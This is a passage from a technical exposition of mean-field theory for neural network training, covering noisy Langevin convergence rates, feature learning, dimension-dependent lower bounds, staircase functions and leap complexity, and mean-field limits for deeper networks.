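Training now minimizes the free energy

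$$\mathcal{F}(\rho)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y-f(x;\rho))^2\right]+\frac{\beta}{2}\int\lVert\theta\rVert^2\,\mathrm{d}\rho+\lambda\int\rho\log\rho\,\mathrm{d}\theta$$

The last integral is the negative of the entropy, and it is smaller for distributions that are more spread out. Since it is strictly convex, there is only one minimizer ρ\*, which satisfies

$$\rho^*(\theta)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{U(\theta;\rho^*)}{\lambda}\right)$$

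This density is positive everywhere. Most neurons sit where U is low, but no region is empty.

### Why noise gives a rate

At any moment of training, let ρ̃_t be the distribution proportional to exp(−U(θ; ρ_t)/λ). The neurons would settle into it if the landscape froze at that moment, as it did in Vaintrob and Greenspan's experiment with neurons trained one at a time. Zhang, Huang and Yu (2022), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compare ρ_t with ρ̃_t in two ways:

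$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\int\rho_t\log\frac{\rho_t}{\tilde\rho_t}\,\mathrm{d}\theta,\qquad I_t=\int\rho_t\left\lVert\nabla\log\frac{\rho_t}{\tilde\rho_t}\right\rVert^2\mathrm{d}\theta$$

Both are zero when the two distributions agree. The argument then takes four steps.

1. The free energy falls at the rate λ²I_t.
2. Suppose that every ρ̃_t satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant ν, meaning that KL_t ≤ (ν/2)I_t. Training then cannot slow down much while ρ_t is still far from ρ̃_t.
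3. Because the loss is convex along mixtures, the remaining gap 𝓕(ρ_t) − 𝓕(ρ\*) is at most λKL_t.
4. The gap therefore shrinks at a rate of at least 2λ/ν times its own size, so

$$\mathcal{F}(\rho_t)-\mathcal{F}(\rho^*)\le e^{-2\lambda t/\nu}\left(\mathcal{F}(\rho_0)-\mathcal{F}(\rho^*)\right)$$

Neurons still move along continuous paths, but noise lets them cross barriers, and the log-Sobolev constant measures how long this takes.

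If U is a single valley with curvature at least β, the constant is at most λ/β and the rate is at least 2β, whatever the noise level. With two valleys, neurons in the wrong one have to climb out by chance. For a barrier of height B, this takes time of order e^(B/λ). The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues has the same form, a rate of at least m·e^(−C/λ). The constant C is 16 times a curvature times the square of the radius within which U may fail to be convex. Even with m = C = 1, the times grow quickly:

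| Noise level λ | Guaranteed rate | Time to reduce the gap tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 51,000 |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 billion |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 6 × 10⁴³ |

Actual training may be much faster than this bound. But one cannot simply choose a high noise level, because training converges exponentially to the minimizer of the free energy, and more noise makes this minimizer more spread out and increases its loss.

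Zhang and colleagues also need a stronger penalty than ordinary weight decay. The curvature of a neuron's output with respect to its input weights is proportional to its output weight, so it has no upper limit. Ordinary weight decay, (β/2)‖θ‖², has constant curvature and cannot offset this. Their proofs use penalties that grow at least as fast as ‖θ‖³. They also assume a smooth activation function, which excludes the exact ReLU, and a loss with bounded slope, which excludes the squared error. As of 2022 they knew of no proof of a convergence rate with ordinary weight decay. Two other papers from that year prove similar rates by assuming that each neuron's output is bounded, which rules out freely trainable output weights.

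### Errors that stop growing with time

Noise can also limit the error due to finite width. In the previous section, the largest gap Δ between a neuron and its twin obeyed dΔ/dt ≤ KΔ + δ, with sampling error δ. Suppose instead that training closes gaps at some rate c. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}\Delta}{\mathrm{d}t}\le -c\,\Delta+\delta\qquad\text{gives}\qquad\Delta(t)\le\frac{\delta}{c}$$

at all times. With c = 1 and δ = 1/√N, the gap never exceeds 0.1 for 100 neurons or 0.01 for 10,000.

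In a single valley, one can prove this by giving each neuron and its twin the same random kicks. The kicks cancel in the difference between their positions, and the curvature draws the two together. With several valleys, a neuron and its twin can end up in different ones, so comparing them individually no longer works. Their distributions can still agree, because noise keeps moving neurons between valleys until each valley holds its proper share. An early sampling error therefore fades.

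For this reason, proofs for the general case compare the distribution of the whole network with that of independent neurons, and use a log-Sobolev inequality in place of the curvature. The simple bound δ/c is also sensitive to the noise level. When λ is small, c may be exponentially small, and the bound is then useless unless the network is exponentially wide.

### What noisy training learns from examples

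So far, nothing says what the neurons in ρ\* compute. Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, answer this for targets of the form

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}a_j\,\sigma(v_j\cdot x)$$

where the v_j are M hidden directions and the positive weights a_j add up to 1. The training data are n noisy examples with Gaussian inputs. The network is an average of neurons σ(w·x) whose weight vectors have length 1 and start out evenly spread over the sphere. It uses the same smooth, bounded σ as the target and has no trainable output weights, so it only has to find the directions.

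If the noise level is well below 1/d and there are enough examples, the neurons cluster around the hidden directions, and the share in each cluster is close to the corresponding a_j. For the target 0.7σ(v₁·x) + 0.3σ(v₂·x), about 70% of the neurons gather near v₁ and 30% near v₂. The entropy term favors an even spread, so the data alone produce the clusters. When λ is far above 1, the entropy term dominates and the distribution stays close to uniform.

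With a single hidden direction v, where the neurons gather depends on k, the lowest positive degree that appears when the activation function σ is expanded in Hermite polynomials, the standard family for Gaussian inputs. If k is odd, the neurons gather near v. If k is even, they may gather near both v and −v, because the leading term has the same value for both.

These clusters reduce the number of examples needed. Close to v_j, a neuron's output is approximately

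$$\sigma(w\cdot x)\approx\sigma(v_j\cdot x)+\sigma'(v_j\cdot x)\,(w-v_j)\cdot x$$

The trained network therefore nearly lies in a space of at most M(d + 1) dimensions. With five hidden directions and 100 inputs, that is 505 dimensions, even though the network is infinitely wide. The mean squared error on new data is of order Md/n, apart from logarithmic factors, roughly what one would expect from fitting the target's Md weights directly. The mean-field description therefore leads to a parameter count in this case, but it is the target's parameter count rather than the network's.

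Methods that keep the initial features fixed, as in the lazy regime, have an error of at least order dᵏ/n, because they must estimate about dᵏ coefficients. With d = 100 and k = 3, and ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes about 100 million examples with fixed features and 10,000 with learned ones. This comparison holds for one hidden direction. For several hidden directions, the theorem of Shang and colleagues requires k = 1, in which case the lower bound for fixed features is only d/n.

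The result describes only the end of training, which may take extremely long to reach. The error contains a term of order λd, up to a logarithmic factor. Reducing this term to d/n requires λ to be about 1/n, which makes the time scale e^(C/λ) exponential in the number of examples, n. Shang and colleagues place their results at training times of order eⁿ or longer. They also give counterexamples in which the network fails because its activation function differs from the target's.

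### Smooth functions that train slowly

Wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function, but Na and Yang (2026) prove in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* that training fits some smooth functions slowly from every start where the weights have finite average squared size.

The inputs are uniform on the cube [0, 1]^d, the activation function has bounded slope, as the ReLU does, and training is noiseless gradient flow. For every smoothness r below d/2, there is a target with r continuous derivatives, all of them at most 1 in size, for which the loss cannot decay faster than

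$$t^{-4r/(d-2r)}$$

The bound holds for any width, even infinite, and any number of training examples. Reaching a loss of ε can therefore take time of order (1/ε)^((d−2r)/(4r)), which is exponential in d when r and ε are fixed.

The proof starts from the linear bound on the size of the weights that also appears in Wojtowytsch's theorem.

1. The average of ‖θ‖² over all neurons grows at most linearly in time.
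2. This average controls the Barron norm of the network, which measures a function by the size of the weights needed to represent it. After time t, the norm is at most a constant times t.
3. Functions with a small Barron norm are easy to integrate numerically. With n well-chosen points, one can estimate the integral of any function of norm 1 to within order n^(−1/2), where n no longer stands for the number of examples.
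4. Smooth functions are harder. Whatever the points are, there is a function with r derivatives that vanishes around all of them and still has an integral of order n^(−r/d).
5. A network of norm κ can match such a function only if κn^(−1/2) is at least of order n^(−r/d). By combining such functions at many scales, Na and Yang obtain one target that networks of norm κ cannot approximate faster than κ^(−2r/(d−2r)). Setting κ proportional to t and squaring the error gives the bound on the loss.

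Good weights therefore exist, but they are too large for gradient flow to reach quickly. The table compares the resulting training times with the number of neurons that approximation theory requires for the hardest functions of the same smoothness. The figures are for a mean squared error of 0.01, with all constants set to 1.

| Inputs d | Derivatives r | Fastest decay of the loss | Training time | Neurons |
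|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | t^(−0.22) | 10⁹ | 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 1 | t^(−0.04) | 10⁴⁹ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 4 | t^(−0.17) | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 10 | t^(−0.5) | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ |

In both columns, the difficulty depends on d/r, so extra smoothness helps a great deal. In the mean-field limit, infinite width supplies all the neurons but does not shorten the training time. The figures show only a trend, because the theorem shows that the loss exceeds any multiple of a slightly faster decay at arbitrarily late times, but does not give the time needed to reach a particular accuracy.

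This lower bound is compatible with both convergence results. Chizat and Bach's theorem does not bound the training time. In noisy training, the free energy converges exponentially, but its minimizer may still have a high loss if the target needs very large weights. Weakening the penalty and the noise would lower that loss but also reduce the guaranteed rate.

Na and Yang prove only that hard targets exist, and they list finding an explicit example as an open problem. It is also unknown whether momentum methods, which reuse earlier steps to speed up gradient descent, avoid the bound. Activation functions steeper than the ReLU may help a little. For σ(t) = t² and a fixed finite width, the exponent changes from 4r/(d − 2r) to 6r/(d − 2r), so the time is still exponential in d.

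The argument does not apply to functions with a finite Barron norm, which include all functions with more than d/2 + 1 continuous derivatives. For these functions, approximation results like Barron's guarantee that a good network of moderate size exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. Chizat and Bach's theorem does not bound how long an infinitely wide network would take to train. Determining whether gradient descent finds a good network of moderate size, or how long an infinitely wide one takes to train, requires following the neurons on more specific targets.

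## Staircase functions: what the neurons come to represent

Functions of a few input bits are simple enough to follow the neurons by hand. Suppose each of the d inputs is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compare two targets:

$$f(x)=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,\qquad g(x)=x_1x_2x_3$$

The functions f and g each depend on only three of the d inputs, and the network is not given which three. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proves that a two-layer network in the mean-field regime can learn f from a number of fresh examples proportional to d, but needs more to learn g.

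Counting neurons does not predict this. Eight ReLU neurons can compute any function of three bits. The sum 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ takes a different value on each of the eight patterns, and eight neurons can match any choice of outputs at eight points on a line. Four neurons are enough for g, because g depends only on x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which takes four values.

A lack of information in the examples does not explain it either. With d = 100, there are 161,700 ways to choose three inputs, and each example of g rules out about half of the wrong choices. Checking every choice against 30 examples would therefore almost always leave only the right one, but gradient descent does not search through a list of candidates in this way.

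### One input after another

Take a single neuron aσ(w·x), and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be its weights on the three relevant inputs. Early in training the network's output is close to zero, so the error is roughly the target itself, and the weight on input i moves with velocity

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}u_i}{\mathrm{d}t}\approx a\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_i\right]$$

Suppose that all input weights start at zero, and write c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the first three derivatives of σ at zero. While the weights are small, σ′(w·x) is about c₁ + c₂(w·x) + ½c₃(w·x)². A product of bits averages to zero unless every bit appears an even number of times, so few terms survive:

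1. The term x₁ in the target gives du₁/dt ≈ ac₁. The weight on x₁ starts to grow immediately.
2. The term x₁x₂ gives du₂/dt ≈ ac₂u₁. The weight on x₂ can grow only once u₁ is nonzero.
3. The term x₁x₂x₃ gives du₃/dt ≈ ac₃u₁u₂, so the weight on x₃ needs both of the others.

Solving these equations in turn gives

$$u_1\approx a\,c_1t,\qquad u_2\approx\tfrac12a^2c_1c_2\,t^2,\qquad u_3\approx\tfrac18a^4c_1^2c_2c_3\,t^4$$

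The weights on the other d − 3 inputs stay at zero.

A neuron's position therefore depends on its output weight. With all constants equal to 1 and t = 0.5, a neuron with a = 1 has weights of about (0.5, 0.125, 0.008), and one with a = −1 has about (−0.5, 0.125, 0.008). The neurons lie along a curve, each mixing the three inputs in different proportions, and none represents x₁x₂ alone.

In their proof, Abbe and colleagues then freeze the input weights and train the output weights, which is a convex problem. They show that the neurons on the curve differ enough from one another to fit every function of the three bits. This requires σ and its first three derivatives to be nonzero at zero. The tanh function fails this condition because its second derivative is zero there, so they use a shifted sigmoid in the experiments.

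### No first push for x₁x₂x₃

For g, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}u_1}{\mathrm{d}t}\approx a\,c_3\,u_2u_3$$

and likewise for the other two weights. Each needs the other two to be nonzero already, so if all three start at zero, none of them moves.

In a real network, the weights start at random values of about 1/√d. A rough estimate then shows how many examples g requires.

1. When the three weights have a similar size u, they grow at a rate of about u². Starting from 1/√d, they take a training time T of about √d to reach order one.
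2. Each example also moves every weight at random. With step size η, the random movements add up to about √(ηT) by time T. They must stay below the initial 1/√d, so η can be at most 1/(dT), or d^(−3/2).
3. Training therefore takes T/η steps, or about d², with one fresh example per step.

For f, the training time T does not depend on d, so η can be of order 1/d and order d examples are enough.

### The merged-staircase property

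To determine which functions behave like f, Abbe and colleagues reduce the distributional dynamics to an equation that no longer contains d. They split each neuron's input weights into u, the weights on the P inputs that the target depends on, and v, the weights on the rest. Flipping the sign of an irrelevant input changes neither the target nor the starting distribution, so at infinite width the network's output never depends on the irrelevant inputs. Each neuron still receives a sum of many small independent terms from these inputs, which is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation ‖v‖.

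Each neuron is then described by a, the P entries of u, and ‖v‖, which is P + 2 numbers in total, or five for f and g. As d grows, the initial weights u shrink to zero. A network of fixed width can learn the target from order d fresh examples exactly when this smaller equation, started from u = 0, can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its monomials can be ordered so that each contains at most one input not found in earlier ones. Both f and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ have this property. The function g lacks it because it introduces three inputs at once, as does x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, because its second term introduces two.

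The property is necessary. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the weight u₂ can move only if u₃ is nonzero, and u₃ can move only if u₂ is nonzero, so both stay at zero. The network never learns the term x₁x₂x₃, and its loss cannot fall below 1, the square of that term's coefficient. Changing the learning rates or weight decay, or using another smooth activation function, does not help.

This does not contradict Chizat and Bach's convergence theorem, which assumes neurons in every direction at the start of training. When d is large, almost no neuron has noticeable weights on the relevant inputs.

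The property is not quite sufficient, because symmetry can prevent the network from learning the target. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ unchanged. Every neuron therefore keeps u₁ = u₂ and u₃ = u₄, so the network always gives x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ the same coefficient, although only the first occurs in the target. But Abbe and colleagues prove that training succeeds with probability one if the coefficients of a merged-staircase function are drawn at random. In a simulation with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, training stalled, but it succeeded after they changed the coefficients of x₂ and x₃ to 0.99 and 1.01.

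The general theorem uses an impractical activation function, a polynomial whose degree for three inputs is about 17 million. A separate theorem allows ordinary smooth activation functions and covers f with any nonzero coefficients.

### Larger leaps

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz extend the idea to functions without the property in a second paper, *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). They define the leap of a function as the largest number of new inputs that any monomial introduces, when the monomials are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for f, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ and 3 for g.

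They conjecture that one-pass training needs about d^(k−1) examples for a leap k of at least 2, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the rough estimate for g. They prove this rate for certain sums of nested monomials with Gaussian inputs, using a modified method that trains one layer at a time and limits the size of the weights. For bits, it remains a conjecture, except for leap 1. The last column of this table is for methods with fixed features.

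| Target | Leap | Examples, one-pass training | Examples, fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | d³ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | d³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | d³ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d | d⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | d⁴ |

Adding the term x₁x₂ to the last function makes it much easier to learn, even though the sum is a more complicated function.

During training, a larger leap appears as a plateau in the loss. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons with d = 100 on a target with four terms, which introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. The network learned the terms one after another, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps.

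The simulations in the 2022 paper give less clear evidence about the exponents. They used 100 inputs (d = 100), 100 neurons and batches of 150 fresh examples. For the four-step staircase, which adds x₁x₂x₃x₄ to f, the limiting equation closely followed the average of ten runs until convergence, and the network learned the terms in order of degree. Without x₁x₂, training escaped the plateau after about d² examples. With x₁x₂x₃ removed as well, it took about d^2.7, or 250,000. The later conjecture predicts about d and d² for these cases. But the runs used only one value of d, so a constant factor of 100 cannot be distinguished from an extra power of d.

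The plateaus also depend on the bits being evenly balanced. If x₂ and x₃ have averages μ₂ and μ₃, the average of g·x₁ is μ₂μ₃ instead of zero, so u₁ starts to move immediately. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) tests this on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ with 50 inputs and 512 ReLU neurons. The plateaus gradually disappeared as the random biases increased from zero to at most 0.5.

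### The cost of fixed features

A kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of n fixed functions, one for each training example, so its predictions lie in a space of at most n dimensions, whichever three inputs matter.

The possible versions of g, one for each choice of three inputs, are mutually perpendicular: the average product of any two is zero. There are d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 of them. A space of n dimensions can capture at most n units of their combined squared length, so on average it captures a share of at most

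$$\frac{6n}{d(d-1)(d-2)}$$

of each. At d = 100, a kernel method needs at least 80,850 examples to bring the average squared error down to 1/2, compared with an error of 1 for always answering zero. The same bound applies to f, because the method also has to fit its term x₁x₂x₃. The easier terms do not help, since the features cannot adapt to them.

In the lazy regime, training is a kernel method with features fixed at the start, so the bound also applies there. Abbe and colleagues prove more generally that learning a polynomial of degree k with any fixed-feature method takes order dᵏ examples and at least as many features. For f, the mean-field regime therefore reduces the number of examples from order d³ to order d.

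This claim is about large d, and the available simulations do not measure the savings. In one, Abbe and colleagues trained 1,000 sigmoid neurons on f with d = 50 and batches of 100. The weights aligned with the three relevant inputs in fewer than 5,000 steps, which could have used up to 500,000 examples. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three inputs out of 50, so the run shows feature learning but not an advantage over kernels.

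Features can also adapt without a neural network. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) analyzes a method that fits a kernel, gives more weight to the input coordinates on which the fit depends most, and fits again. After a fixed number of rounds, the method learns polynomials of leap p from slightly more than dᵖ examples, which for f is slightly more than d.

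### Using the same data twice

The gradient descent results so far assume that training uses each example only once. In practice, training usually goes through the data many times, and this can change which functions are hard to learn.

Suppose that a small first step with learning rate ρ adds ρayσ′(w·x)x to a neuron's weights. On the same example, the neuron's total w·x then changes by

$$\rho\,a\,y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\lVert x\rVert^2$$

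Since ‖x‖² is about d, a learning rate of order 1/d is enough for a noticeable change on the same example. The second step on that example therefore contains y inside σ′ as well as in front of it, so training in effect correlates the inputs with a nonlinear function of the label. On a fresh example, the change is smaller by a factor of about √d, because two random inputs are nearly perpendicular.

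Reusing a batch can make a large difference for Gaussian inputs. Suppose y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input along one unknown direction. The average of yz is zero, so a fresh batch gives a neuron no initial push toward that direction, and the leap is 3. But the average of y³z is 324, so cubing the label makes the direction detectable. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, trained a single ReLU neuron with 5,000 inputs on 15,000 examples of this target and averaged the results over 32 runs. The neuron was clearly correlated with the right direction after two steps on the same batch, but learned nothing when each step used a new batch.

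Dandi and colleagues also prove that order d examples and two steps are enough to find such directions. This disproves a conjecture in the 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues, under which the number of examples for a leap of 3 could be reduced only to d^(3/2). The proof covers discrete steps, but Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow on a fixed list of examples to find the same directions. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of order d examples. For targets like this one, with a suitable activation function, the correlation becomes positive after any fixed fraction of n steps.

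Symmetric targets take longer to learn. If reversing a direction leaves the target unchanged, no function of the label correlates with that direction, and Dandi and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps finds it. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues show in *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) that the delay is modest for polynomials of Gaussian inputs. When training takes two gradient steps on each example, order d(log d)² examples are enough to find the relevant directions.

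This applies to the Gaussian version of g, the product y = z₁z₂z₃. The average of y² is 1 but the average of y²z₁² is 3, so squaring the label makes it possible to detect that z₁ matters. When the inputs are bits, y is always 1 or −1, so y² is always 1. Any function of such a label has the form α + βy, so transforming the label gives no new information. Arnaboldi and colleagues therefore list such products of a few bits among the functions that remain hard.

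The gap between f and g therefore remains for bits, but with Gaussian inputs it shrinks to logarithmic factors. Sequential learning still occurs. Arnaboldi and colleagues show that, in a generalized form of the staircase, neurons can learn some of the remaining hard directions after they have learned others.

### What individual neurons do

The loss can fall in steps even if no group of neurons specializes in a particular step. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replace the hidden layer with a model that has no neurons at all. It has one scale r_i for each input and one coefficient b for each monomial. For the two-step staircase z₁ + z₁z₂, its loss is

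$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\left(1-k_1r_1b_1\right)^2+\tfrac12\left(1-k_{12}\,r_1r_2\,b_{12}\right)^2$$

where the constants k₁ and k₁₂ depend on the activation function and the variances of the inputs. At first, b₁₂ grows at a rate of k₁₂r₁r₂. Learning the first term increases r₁, which speeds up the second.

They compared this model with networks of 8,192 neurons trained on batches of 10,000 fresh examples. On staircases with two and three terms, the predicted steps in the loss occurred at roughly the right times. However, these runs had only two or three inputs, all relevant, so the network did not have to pick out the relevant inputs from many others. The inputs were also Gaussian with very unequal variances. In the two-term case, the first variance was about 1,000 times the second, which by itself delays learning of the second term. Turnbull and colleagues saw clear steps only with such large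 ratios.

They also tracked the variance of each neuron's total input during training:

| Target | Behavior of the neurons |
|---|---|
| z₁ | All grow on the same timescale |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ | Mild differences, no dominant group |
| (z₁² − 1) + (z₂² − 1) | About 500 grow far more than the rest |

For the quadratic target, the specialized group seems to reduce the loss earlier than the model predicts. For the staircase, the neurons differ only in degree. The early calculation for f similarly spreads the neurons along a single curve. Each result comes from a single random start, and Turnbull and colleagues leave open how specialization depends on the target and the training settings.

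### Longer staircases and deeper networks

A two-layer network may find the relevant inputs quickly but combine them poorly. Abbe and colleagues saw this when they trained networks on f with 50 Gaussian inputs instead of bits. A two-layer network with 1,000 sigmoid neurons soon aligned with the three relevant inputs but fitted the separate terms of f poorly. A five-layer network of the same width, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, fitted f better and faster. The five-layer network also used ReLU neurons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. But depth separation cannot explain the difference, because a two-layer network can easily approximate f.

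Depth may matter more for longer staircases. The proof for two-layer networks requires a number of examples proportional to d·e^(e^P) for a staircase with P steps. The factor e^(e^P) is about 500 million for P = 3 and exceeds 10⁶⁴ for P = 5. Abbe and colleagues note that an ordinary exponential in P is enough if the target also contains each input as a separate term, but a plain staircase contains only x₁ as a separate term. They conjecture that two-layer networks cannot avoid exponential growth in P, and that only deeper networks can reduce it to a polynomial. Earlier work achieved polynomial growth with P layers, but used sparsely connected networks and an unusual training method.

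## What replaces a single distribution in networks with three or more layers

In a two-layer network, each hidden neuron is a point in a space whose dimension doesn't depend on the width, so a density over that space can describe the whole layer. This stops working as soon as a second hidden layer is added. With N neurons in each hidden layer, no biases, and the 1/N factor applied to both sums, a three-layer network is

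$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N a_k\,\sigma\big(h_k(x)\big),\qquad h_k(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N u_{ik}\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

Neuron k of the second hidden layer has N incoming weights, $u_{1k},\dots,u_{Nk}$, and one output weight. These weights form a point in 101 dimensions if N = 100 and in 10,001 dimensions if N = 10,000, so there is no fixed space in which the distribution of the layer's neurons could approach a limit as N grows.

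Nguyen (2019) points out in *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* that the neurons of the second hidden layer also share their inputs. Swapping two neurons of the first hidden layer leaves the function unchanged only if we also swap the two corresponding incoming weights of every neuron in the second hidden layer. A middle weight (a weight between two hidden layers) belongs to a pair of neurons rather than to one. One can avoid the problem by passing only a low-dimensional signal from one wide layer to the next, as Ren, Zhou and Ge do for the ball function, discussed in the next section. The approaches below keep both layers wide.

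### Labels instead of positions

Pham and Nguyen (2021), in *Global Convergence of Three-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime*, give each neuron a random label. Neurons in the first hidden layer have labels c, neurons in the second have labels c′, and both kinds come from fixed probability distributions. The weights are functions of the labels: w(c), u(c, c′) and a(c′). The sums become averages over labels:

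$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c'}\big[a(c')\,\sigma(h(x,c'))\big],\qquad h(x,c')=\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[u(c,c')\,\sigma(w(c)\cdot x)\big]$$

Pham and Nguyen call the labels together with the starting functions a neuronal embedding. To build a network with hidden layers of 100 and 200 neurons, one draws 100 labels c and 200 labels c′ and sets the 20,000 middle weights to the values u(c, c′). If the labels were numbers between 0 and 1 and u were smooth, the weight matrix would resemble a photograph of a surface, and a wider network would be a photograph of the same surface with more pixels. Independent random weights require more complicated labels, but Pham and Nguyen prove that suitable ones exist.

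Training changes the functions and leaves the labels alone. For half the squared error, a middle weight moves with velocity

$$\partial_t u(c,c')=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,a(c')\,\sigma'(h(x,c'))\,\sigma(w(c)\cdot x)\big]$$

The N² middle weights each have a gradient of order 1/N², so their learning rate has to grow like N². The learning rate for the input and output weights only has to grow like N.

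A real network stays close to this limit in the same sense as before. If both hidden layers have width N, then up to time T no weight differs from its counterpart in the limit by more than about

$$\frac{e^{K(1+T^K)}}{\sqrt N}$$

with high probability, apart from a logarithmic factor and an error from the step size. The bound does not contain the input dimension, but it grows at least exponentially with training time, like the general bounds for two layers. Nguyen's experiments are more encouraging. In training runs on MNIST with four-layer networks of width 100 to 1,600, the performance curves of the wider networks nearly coincided.

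### A convergence theorem for three layers

Pham and Nguyen also prove that three-layer networks reach the best possible loss if training converges. Their main assumptions are these:

- The starting weights are independent, and the input weights cover the whole of d-dimensional space.
- The activation functions are smooth, and those in the hidden layers are bounded. The slope in the second hidden layer is never zero. Tanh qualifies, but the ReLU does not.
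- Sums of first-layer neurons can approximate any function of the input.
- The weights converge during training, and the velocities of the middle weights go to zero uniformly over the first hidden layer.
- Either the output weights stay fixed and are not all zero, or training starts with a lower loss than a network whose last layer receives only zeros.

With tanh neurons and middle weights of mean zero, the infinitely wide network starts at exactly that constant output. In this case, the theorem covers only training with fixed output weights.

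The proof looks at the middle weights at the end of training:

1. If they have stopped moving, the average in the velocity formula is zero for every pair of labels.
2. Suppose the first-layer neurons still cover all directions. An expression whose average product with every σ(w·x) is zero must itself be zero, because these functions can approximate anything. So for almost every input x, the average error at x, multiplied by a(c′)σ′(h(x, c′)), is zero.
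3. Some output weights are nonzero and the slope σ′ never vanishes, so the average error at x is zero. No function of x does better.

Step 2 may fail at the end of training, since the neurons of successful networks often concentrate in a few places. Pham and Nguyen therefore use a topological argument like Chizat and Bach's to show that the neurons cover all directions at every finite time. They then use the uniform convergence of the velocities to extend the conclusion to the limit.

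The two-layer theorems relied on a convex loss, but this argument also covers non-convex losses if the targets are noiseless and the loss is zero wherever its slope is zero. The uniform convergence assumption is hard to verify but necessary, since under the same conditions a network that violates it cannot reach the best loss. Like Chizat and Bach's theorem, the result does not specify how long training takes or what width is sufficient.

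### Why independent weights fail from four layers on

The theorem does not extend to deeper networks with independent starting weights. Nguyen and Pham (2021), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, show how the extension fails in networks with at least four layers of weights when all biases in a layer start at the same value.

In a network with three hidden layers, the value of each neuron in the second is an average over N independent incoming weights. By the law of large numbers, this average is the same for every neuron in that layer. The training signal that comes back from the third hidden layer is an average over N independent outgoing weights, so it is also the same for every neuron. All the neurons in the second hidden layer therefore compute the same function of the input throughout training. This doesn't happen in a three-layer network,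 which has two hidden layers, because each neuron in the second has its own single output weight, so its training signal isn't averaged over many weights.

In networks with five or more layers, training shifts all the weights between two middle layers by the same amount. If both layers have 10,000 neurons, training effectively adjusts one number instead of 100 million.

*Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud, 2021) proves that with the usual mean-zero weights and a smooth activation function with σ(0) = 0, an infinitely wide network with four or more layers never learns anything. Both averages are zero, so the second and third hidden layers output zero and no signal gets back to the first. Every gradient has at least one of these zeros as a factor.

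A finite network is not exactly at this point. In a four-layer ReLU network with 10,000 neurons per layer, typical values are about 0.01 in the second hidden layer, 0.0001 in the third and 0.000001 at the output. Hajjar and colleagues show that a very large first step can amplify these small values. At this width, the first step needs a learning rate 10,000 times the usual one for the input and output weights, and 100 times the usual one for the middle weights. The rates must then drop back, or the hidden values explode. The proof covers smooth activation functions similar to the ReLU, and the ReLU itself behaved the same way in experiments.

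Two other remedies did worse. Initial weights with a nonzero mean let training start, but all the weights in a middle layer then receive the same update. Larger biases also help the network leave its starting point, but the updates then depend only weakly on the input.

Nguyen and Pham instead give up independent initial weights. They use a condition called bidirectional diversity, introduced in *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Pham and Nguyen, 2020). The condition treats a neuron's incoming weights as a function of the labels in the previous layer and its outgoing weights as a function of the labels in the next layer. For any such pair of functions, some neurons must start with weights close to both. Independent weights fail this condition because averaging them against any fixed function gives the same result for every neuron. One satisfies it by choosing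 the functions first and then sampling the network from them, which makes the weights correlated.

Training preserves this diversity. To find neurons near a given pattern at time T, one can run the training equations backwards from that pattern to time zero. Some neurons start near the resulting point, and by continuity they end up near the pattern. The last hidden layer can therefore still represent any function at every finite time. An argument like the one for three layers then shows that the loss reaches its lowest possible value at any depth, again provided that training converges. However, practitioners do not initialize networks this way.

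### Averaging only at the output

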